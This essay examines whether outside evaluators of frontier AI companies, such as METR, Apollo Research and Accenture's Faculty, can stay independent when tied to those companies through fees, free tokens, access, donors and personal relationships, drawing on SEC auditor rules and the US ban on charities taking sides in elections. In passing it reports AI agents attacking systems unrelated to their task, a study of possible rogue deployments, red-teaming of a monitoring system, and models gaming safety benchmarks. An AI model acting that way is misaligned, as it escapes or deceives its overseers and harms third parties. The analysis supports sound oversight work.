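# Can AI evaluators paid by AI companies be independent? Lessons from US charity law and nonpartisan think tanks

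## Who evaluates AI companies, and what independence means

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models or review its safety practices. The companies discussed here, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models currently available. Their evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that spun out of the Alignment Research Center in December 2023; research labs such as Apollo Research; and, since September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators work under terms they agree with each company, and the company decides which evaluators get access.

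METR's list of publications includes pre-deployment evaluations, in which it tests a model before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also does red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weak points. In an exercise that METR reported in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. METR investigates incidents as well.

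Other assessments cover a company as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside the participating companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies shared models and internal information with METR, which grouped its findings under means, motive and opportunity.

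Evaluators also check a company's own argument that its models are safe. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's published risk reports, in which Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied in part on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

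### Why outsiders depend on the evaluator's word

AI companies also assess themselves, with full access to their own systems. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal assessment was then the more mature practice. But it thought internal assessment was unlikely to be enough, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would.

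Outside evaluators usually cannot publish the evidence they see, so the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety evidence private: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Anthropic's solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then share reasoned conclusions with the public.

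METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a summary of the study, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time evaluators spent a little more than eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

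Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions and a description of the evidence, but they cannot check how METR reasoned from one to the other. That reasoning required judgment. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude from it.

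The same difficulty arises when the evaluator and the company disagree. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out on the same day, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would struggle to judge who was right.

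Contracts can also limit what readers learn by letting a company veto a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto the review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed and must trust that it blocked no others. The reviewers expected different terms in future.

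In a field with settled methods, readers can at least check whether an evaluator followed them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, doubts that AI safety has such methods yet. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model that does well on a safety benchmark may have learned in training to game it. Cotra thinks auditing and verification are valuable but worries that discussion of them has advanced faster than the science. If Cotra is right, an evaluator's report contains a good deal of personal judgement, so readers need some reason to trust the evaluator.

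### September to November 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, these questions mostly concerned specialists. That summer, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. The attack became known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, after the agents' developer and a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took it as a warning to the whole industry.

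On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei wanted such teams to verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He cited a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar pledge the same day.

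Within days, Gyges (2026) objected to the banking comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges answered "No", arguing in part that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor. However, Amodei had also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

The first agreement came on 18 September, when Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic was paying its evaluator, though, as *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes, it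 said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also wrote that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The previous December, however, the AI Evaluator Forum had issued AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations in general.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, followed on 29 September. In it, AI companies promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but noted that the signatories had left open who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm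 that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules, which is a reason to read the proposed remedy with some care, but the omission can be checked against the text of the accord.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff had been working there since 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, so the announcement expanded an existing relationship. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

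OpenAI signed its own agreements on 16 November, with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, went through them:

- Apollo Research is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, to study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), is to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
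- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training by trial and reward. The two have also agreed in outline on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is the fourth.

OpenAI gives each assessor the internal resources it thinks the assessment needs. Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but doubted that this amounted to the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work. The word "embedded" thus already covered rather different arrangements, including a team with broad access and specialists whose main readers are the client's own engineers.

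That same month, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. For now, the arrangements rest on promises and contracts.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Everyone involved in these events wanted independent evaluators. Financial auditors have long distinguished two meanings of independence. An evaluator is independent in fact if the company's interests do not alter its judgement, and independent in appearance if a reasonable, informed outsider would believe that they do not.

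The pair comes from financial auditing, which has a similar problem. A listed company draws up its accounts and pays an outside accountant to check them, and investors who will never see the ledgers decide whether to rely on the result. Under its auditor independence rule, Rule 2-01 of Regulation S-X, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) will not treat an accountant as independent if the accountant is not in fact capable of objective and impartial judgement on every issue in the engagement, or if a reasonable investor, knowing all the relevant facts and circumstances, would conclude that the accountant is not.

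The second ground is the reasonable-observer test. For AI, the observer is a member of the public, a legislator or a customer instead of an investor. The observer is reasonable, so a partisan's suspicion or a friend's confidence is not enough to decide the matter. The observer also knows the relevant facts, including ties that were never made public, so an evaluator cannot pass by keeping a relationship quiet. The observer decides whether the evaluator is *capable* of impartial judgement, and nobody needs to prove that a particular report was biased. Such proof would often be impossible, since bias is hard to detect in a document full of judgement calls.

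To apply the test, the SEC considers whether a relationship gives the accountant and client shared or conflicting interests, leads the accountant to audit their own work, has the accountant act as the client's manager or employee, or makes the accountant the client's advocate. Desai gives an AI example of auditing one's own work, in which a firm helps to design a company's safety controls and later issues a favourable report on them. Whether an evaluator is acting as an employee is less clear for embedded evaluators, who have an employee's access by design. Access alone does not make them employees, but a team that spent its days fixing the client's models would be close to it.

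METR's case shows how independence in appearance can differ from independence in fact. METR says some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges compared these ties with the standard for accountants, for whom a past romance or a shared home with someone at the audited firm would normally count as a conflict, and concluded that METR would probably have to recuse itself. That argument concerns appearance. The May review, in which METR told the public that Anthropic's evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion, bears on independence in fact. It is some evidence that METR will publish criticism, though METR may have risked little by doing so, since it accepted the conclusion anyway. An evaluator with no visible ties could still lack independence in fact if it softened its findings in the hope of being asked back.

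Anthropic defines independence more narrowly than the SEC does. It writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This leaves out friendships, marriages and past jobs, which a reasonable observer might well care about. The appearance of independence also matters more than usual in AI evaluation, because when a company redacts most of the evidence, sceptics can't check the result by rerunning the test. The evaluator's relationships are then among the few things outsiders can still examine, since disclosing them reveals no trade secrets.

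### Neutrality between parties and independence from a client

"Neutral" is ambiguous as well. It can mean that an organisation takes no side between political parties or other rivals for power or influence, or that it is independent of the company it is judging. An evaluator whose board is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans could still depend on one AI company for its income, and an evaluator with no ties to any AI company could campaign openly for one party.

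Critics of the evaluators have tended to raise both matters at once. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for being close both to the companies they would be policing and to effective altruism. That movement tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Critics who object to closeness to the companies worry that evaluators depend on a client and will produce findings that are too mild. The charge of closeness to effective altruism resembles one of party bias, although the movement is not a party, and the worry there is more likely that findings will be too alarming.

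Concerns about METR's dependence on AI companies and about its staff's beliefs about AI need separate answers. METR told Curi that it takes no funding from frontier labs, which addresses only the first concern. Appointing sceptics of AI risk to its board would address the complaint about effective altruism, but it wouldn't change METR's relationship with Anthropic. Ties to the industry are also not always a sign of favour. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models, so a rule that excluded everyone with connections might also exclude much of the expertise.

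### The proposal under examination

Under the proposal, evaluators could accept money, or goods worth money such as free model use, from the companies they evaluate, on two conditions. The first is a legal duty to stay neutral. It is modelled on the US rule for 501(c)(3) organisations, which are charities and research and educational bodies exempt from income tax under that section of the tax code. They may not support or oppose any candidate for public office. The second is a reputational test, which requires that informed people from opposing camps trust that the evaluator's findings are its own. It is modelled on think tanks such as Brookings, which seek a reputation for fairness across political lines through politically mixed leadership and published rules.

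## How an AI company can influence its evaluator

Under the proposal, an evaluator may take an AI company's money if it meets the two conditions, so the conditions need to address the ways companies gain influence. Payment is the most obvious, but the company also decides which evaluators get access, what they see and what they may publish. In a small field, its staff and investors often know the evaluators personally. A rule that limits one of these sources of influence can leave the others in place.

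### Fees and other business

An evaluator is lab-funded if it receives money, or goods worth money, from a company it evaluates. Accenture is the clearest example because Anthropic pays it directly. If its Faculty team reported a serious problem, it would be criticising the client whose fees support its work.

An evaluator's other business with an AI company may matter more than its fee. Nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced a commercial partnership with Accenture. The two companies set up a joint business group with its own sales effort. They planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, sell a joint product to heads of corporate IT, and develop services for banks, insurers, health companies and government agencies. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. As Stanciuc pointed out, this gave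 Anthropic's first embedded evaluator the largest deployment of Claude Code.

Accenture therefore earns money when its clients adopt Claude. If Faculty reported that a new Claude model could get around its safeguards, that would be a problem for Anthropic and for any Accenture consultants who had just persuaded a bank to install the model. The SEC looks for shared interests of this kind when it judges whether a financial auditor is independent. These interests would remain even if the fee came from a pool, as Anthropic says it would prefer, because the business group would still exist.

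Accenture installs Claude for banks, so it has good reason to learn about faults before its clients do. That gives it a motive to look hard for faults and report them to Anthropic promptly, but a much weaker motive to tell the public.

### Free model use

METR states on its website that it has accepted no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are small units of text that AI companies use to measure and sell the use of their models.

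According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. They were not paid but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits for running models. The evidence included about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents.

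Gyges sees little difference between cash and tokens, since tokens are the main product these companies sell. Gyges thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling its tokens, but is sure it never would. In Gyges's view, refusing cash while accepting tokens "may be a reasonable ethical position", but it doesn't make an evaluator independent.

METR is a lab-funded evaluator by the definition above. How much that matters depends on how it uses its free tokens. Tokens that an investigator uses to study OpenAI's own transcripts are close to being part of the access, like a desk or a laptop, and they leave METR no richer. But METR would otherwise have to use donations to buy tokens for general research and engineering, so if a company withdrew those tokens after a harsh report, METR would need to raise more money or do less research. An outsider would want to know what share of the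 free tokens goes to each use.

### Access, and being asked back

Evaluators need unreleased models, internal data and conversations with staff, which only the company can supply. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, for which Anthropic gave it ten working days of access. An evaluator that depends on a company in this way needs its goodwill to finish the current evaluation and to get the next one.

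METR has been unusually frank about the effect on its work. In a footnote to the incident report, it says that it relies on strong working relationships with companies. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage AI developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and METR admits that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

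This is the best direct evidence that a company's control over access can affect a published report, because it comes from the evaluator. METR gave up some of its independence in fact, at least over presentation and redaction. Its motive was partly public-spirited, since the investigators wanted companies to keep volunteering information about incidents, which also benefits the public. But readers may be unable to tell whether an evaluator softened a report for this reason or to keep a fee.

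Gyges treats revocable access as the least of the objections to METR. The footnote suggests that it belongs nearer the top.

Companies do not always punish criticism, however. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for the investigators. The investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and later complained that the data were incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. In October, five months after METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access. A harder test would be an evaluator announcing that a company should not release a model it was about to launch.

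### Control over publication

Companies also have a say in what evaluators publish, and the terms vary by assessment. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, METR wrote a first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic then published it in the model's system card, the document released with it.

METR published its November assessments itself. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

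OpenAI's terms for the incident investigation were similar. METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording for each redaction. If they failed to agree about something important, the report would begin with a statement of the disagreement.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By METR's account, OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes, but it limited direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report to OpenAI had contained more than a hundred, and METR paraphrased some of the others for the public. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI is the more open company, because METR was studying a past attack at OpenAI and the current pace of research at Anthropic. A competitor would learn far more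 from evidence about the pace of research.

Apollo Research has published the terms of its new assessment at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The ban on removing findings for being unfavourable is worth having, but outsiders will find it hard to check whether OpenAI complies, since most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model are also confidential.

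Another term bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that colleagues skipped a safety test. Embedded evaluators are there to hear such things, but OpenAI would decide whether to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer said.

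Unlike redactions, edits often leave no trace. After OpenAI commented on the incident report, METR changed its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Redwood Research gives the same account on its own site. Some of the changes presumably corrected mistakes or made the report easier to follow, but readers who see only the final version cannot tell which. METR did better with its May review of Anthropic's risk report, publishing both the original and an updated version of the review, with an appendix on the differences.

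### Equity

In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an interpretability company that is now one of the assessors of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The investment could make Goodfire harsher on OpenAI, if it affects Goodfire's judgement at all, and could make OpenAI more careful about what it lets Goodfire see. A more familiar conflict of interest would arise if Goodfire evaluated Anthropic, its own investor.

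Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests that money was not Goodfire's only concern. Still, a firm that a client might want to buy has a reason to keep that client happy, whether or not anyone makes an offer.

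Anthropic's rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate would not cover either situation, because here the AI company owns shares in the evaluator or might want to. Anthropic's other rule, against financial dependence, might apply if a stake were large enough.

### Hiring in both directions

People move between AI companies and evaluators. Curi reported in September that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

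The prospect of a job at an AI company can influence the people evaluating it. Someone who earns a nonprofit salary and would like to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to annoy it. Someone who has just left Anthropic may still have friends or shares there, or may agree with it about which risks matter. But former employees also know where to look for problems. One who worked on training systems, for example, is more likely to notice that a dataset is incomplete. Some people also leave because they disagree with what the company is doing.

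### Donors with stakes in AI companies

An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies needs other funders, and some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in AI. According to Gyges, the main source of nonprofit money for work on AI is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR spun out. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient.

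Gyges writes that METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient, but that its recent funding includes $10 million from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. If Gyges is right about the grants, some of METR's budget comes from Anthropic investors through two or three intermediaries. That doesn't show that anyone planned it, or that those investors have any say over METR's reports.

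METR lists its main donors, who include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR does not mention investors when it states this rule, although someone with a large holding in Anthropic could gain more from the company's success than most of its employees.

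Donor lists can also name an intermediary instead of the donor. METR credits recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund without naming the donor, so a reader who wanted to check the donor's interests in AI companies would first have to find the name elsewhere. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records a $548,000 grant in the fund's 2025 round and lists Jaan Tallinn as the source.

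It is hard to predict which way such donors would push an evaluator, if they pushed at all. They might like mild reports because they are shareholders, or expect alarming ones because they give money to reduce the dangers of AI. In either case, an evaluator with many donors is safer because it can keep operating if it loses one.

### Friendship and marriage

METR acknowledges social ties between its staff and people at AI companies. It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that the standard for accountants would extend to the evaluators' managers, because those managers control the careers of the people doing the work.

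Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety official who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had concluded, which means the investigator was not examining a company whose foundation their spouse helped govern. A reasonable observer might still ask when OpenAI first approached Christiano, which Curi did not report. There is no evidence that the marriage affected the report.

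Changing an evaluator's funding would not affect ties like these. The evaluator can keep a person with a close tie off a particular assessment, but that gets harder when it is small and many of its staff know people at the company.

### Bias without bad faith

These channels can work without anyone lying. An evaluator makes many small decisions, such as which tests to run, which odd results to follow up, whether to call a risk "plausible" or "likely", and which findings to put in the summary. Most of these could reasonably go either way. If the evaluator likes the company's staff or hopes to be hired again next year, it may lean slightly towards the company's reading each time. The finished report will then be milder than one from an evaluator without those ties, even though its writers could defend every sentence and would sincerely deny any bias.

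Honesty therefore does not guarantee independence in fact. The risk is greatest when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR found much of it was in its November study of Anthropic. METR noticed the pressure during the OpenAI investigation and recorded it, but evaluators are probably under such pressure more often than they notice.

Other industries have had the same problem. Bak-Coleman mentions tobacco, where Philip Morris funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, and pharmaceuticals, for which the essay links to a review of industry sponsorship and research outcomes by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. In medicine, reviewers can compare drug trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others. Almost every in-depth AI evaluation needs the company's cooperation, so there is no comparable group of evaluations without ties to the company. Nobody yet knows how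 large the bias in AI evaluation is, and it may be small.

### The critiques by Gyges and Bak-Coleman

Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because of the social ties but also because METR is too small. Anthropic employs thousands of people. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Gyges argues that even a wholly independent METR could not keep a proper record of what Anthropic does. The six-person team that Anthropic has since let in does not change those proportions much. But this objection is about METR's capacity, and a larger METR with the same friends and donors would be no more independent.

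Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie, intended to sabotage regulation. The ties that Gyges documents support the view that the comparison exaggerated METR's independence from Anthropic and its power over the company. They are not evidence of what Amodei intended, and Amodei's essay also asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would cost little and would let outsiders judge METR on something other than its own description.

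The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter asking AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman examined who funds and staffs the forum's own members and found that, with a few exceptions, they belong to a tightly connected group. In this group, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators.

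Bak-Coleman uses a comparison with the oil industry to show how this arrangement might look from outside. BP and Shell take the place of the AI companies, a charity with a name like "Carboniferous Giving" provides the money, and an organisation called "Cleaner Futures" does the evaluating. Bak-Coleman clearly doubts that putting a 501(c)(3) organisation between the oil companies and their inspectors would remove the companies' influence. This doubt bears directly on the proposal, which takes one of its two conditions from the rules for 501(c)(3) organisations.

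Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares, and replies that the problem is the structure, not anyone's intentions. The argument is strong on the appearance of independence but weaker on independence in fact, because a map of connections doesn't measure how much influence each one gives. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser at Transluce. That link gives no AI company any influence, but it makes METR and Transluce, two of OpenAI's four assessors, less separate than they look, so their agreement should count for a little less.

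### What METR and others answer

METR's first answer is that it takes no cash from AI companies, which is true but addresses only one channel of influence. Its second is to disclose its use of free tokens, its social ties, the terms of its access and even the pressure it felt while drafting. Its critics rely heavily on these disclosures, and Gyges praises METR for its candour.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should write down any conflicts in full, along with what the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They should then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading it. This is close to the SEC's test. Bak-Coleman criticizes METR by applying its test to the whole network of donors and former employees instead of to the staff on one assessment. METR can deal with an investigator's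 conflict by taking that person off the project, but this doesn't work for conflicts involving the donors who pay for everyone's salaries.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI, lost its independence in appearance because its funding was not disclosed early enough. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but this became public only around the turn of 2025. Whether or not the money had affected any of the problems, readers had judged the benchmark without a fact that a reasonable observer would want to know, and they had to reconsider results they had already accepted. When METR reported its $400,000 in credits alongside its findings, readers could at least take both into account from the start.

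AI companies and safety officials also defend the evaluators' ties by saying that there are few experts. They are probably right that experts are scarce, though the companies have an obvious interest in saying so. But Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing groups are too close to the top companies. He also reports that other businesses, such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, already evaluate AI systems for clients. A firm from outside the safety community may have fewer friendships but more business interests, as Accenture does.

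Better methods would ease the problem for every kind of evaluator. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If outsiders could repeat a test and get the same result, the first evaluator's personal ties would matter less. But outsiders can't yet repeat tests that rely on evidence companies keep private.

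METR can also point to its published disagreements with Anthropic. It published the November one, over the early warning threshold, while its staff were working inside the company. These reports are evidence that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but not that it disagrees as often as an evaluator without ties would.

### The channels side by side

| Channel | How it can affect the evaluator | Example | What outsiders can see |
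|---|---|---|---|
| Fees and other business | Criticism puts income or a shared product at risk | Anthropic pays Accenture, which also sells services built on Claude | The existence of the deals, but rarely their detailed terms |
| Free model use | The evaluator would have to pay for its research another way | METR used about $400,000 in credits while investigating OpenAI | Only what the evaluator reports |
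| Renewal of access | A harsh report may mean no further invitations | METR's concern for future cooperation affected its drafting at OpenAI | Very little, unless the evaluator admits it |
| Control over publication | The company removes evidence or asks for changes | Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence | Redactions, if the terms allow the evaluator to mention them; edits seldom |
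| Equity | The evaluator shares an owner's interests, or hopes for a buyer | Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI | Announced investments |
| Hiring | Staff hope for a job at the company, or keep loyalties from an old one | An Anthropic employee moved to METR | Past jobs, but not future hopes |
| Donors with stakes in AI | The evaluator avoids upsetting people who profit from the company | Coefficient Giving's money reached METR through RAND, according to Gyges | Named donors, but not always the people behind a fund |
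| Friendship and marriage | Sympathy makes the company's explanations easier to accept | An investigator of the OpenAI incident is married to a later board member of OpenAI's foundation | Marriages sometimes; friendships mostly when evaluators disclose them |

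## The ban on charities taking sides in elections

The proposal's first condition, a legal duty to stay neutral, comes from the tax rules for US charities. If a charity supports or opposes a candidate for public office, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may withdraw its tax exemption. Charities can still campaign for a law, condemn a policy or publish research that embarrasses one party more than the other.

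### What the statute forbids

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code is much stricter about elections than about lobbying. A charity may lobby as long as attempts to influence legislation are not a "substantial part" of its activities. It can also choose, under section 501(h), to have its lobbying measured against a spending limit. But it may not "participate in, or intervene in" any campaign for or against a candidate at all, even by publishing or distributing a statement.

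The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), an official ruling with 21 worked examples, sets out how the regulations define these terms. The ban covers both direct and indirect participation. A candidate is anyone who seeks national, state or local elective office, or whom others propose for it. The definition doesn't cover appointed posts, so a charity could oppose the president's choice of a federal agency head without breaking the ban.

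The ban, known as the Johnson Amendment, dates from 1954, when Lyndon Johnson, then a senator, proposed it as a floor amendment. Congress has considered softening it several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026). In the early 2000s, the House voted down a bill that would have let churches do a limited amount of campaigning. The Free Speech Fairness Act, which its supporters keep reintroducing, would let charities make political statements in the ordinary course of their work if the cost was trivial. A draft of the 2017 tax reform contained a similar exception, but Congress removed it before passing the law, so even a single statement that costs almost nothing can still break the ban.

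The main legal defence of the ban comes from a case about lobbying. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation* (1983), a nonprofit argued that the lobbying limit violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had only declined to subsidise the organisation's speech through tax exemption and deductible donations, not stopped it from speaking. Supporters of the campaign ban likewise argue that neutrality is a condition of the subsidy, which an organisation can give up if it wants to endorse candidates. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a First Amendment challenge to the ban itself.

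### How the IRS decides cases

Charities may take positions on policy, including on issues that divide the candidates. It is harder to tell whether a statement about an issue is allowed when it also works as a statement about a candidate. The IRS has no formula and weighs all the facts and circumstances. It considers whether the statement identifies a candidate, expresses approval or disapproval of the candidate's position, is made close to an election, or mentions voting. It also considers whether the candidates disagree about the issue, whether the charity speaks about it regularly, and whether something other than the election explains the timing.

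In one of two IRS examples about advertisements, a university buys full-page newspaper ads shortly before a primary in which Senator C is running. In the ads, the university describes a pending bill on access to college, notes that Senator C has opposed similar measures, and asks readers to tell the senator to vote for the bill. The IRS finds no violation because the Senate is about to vote on the bill, education has not been an issue between the candidates, and the ads don't mention the election.

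In the contrasting example, an education charity starts running radio ads shortly before Governor E seeks re-election. The ads give statistics on underfunded schools and end, "Tell Governor E what you think about our under-funded schools." The governor's opponent has been campaigning on the governor's veto of a tax increase for schools. No vote on school funding is due, and the charity has not been running similar ads. The IRS counts this as intervention, even though the ads do not mention the governor's position. The university's ads openly criticise a senator's record but are lawful, because the IRS decided both cases on timing and context.

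A charity can break the ban without naming a candidate. In another example, the director of a community development charity speaks at its annual dinner a month before a state senate election. One candidate wants to fund mass transit and the other wants to improve the highways. The director tells the guests that the district needs mass transit and that they should use their power when they vote for their state senator. This breaks the ban because anyone following the race would know which candidate the director meant.

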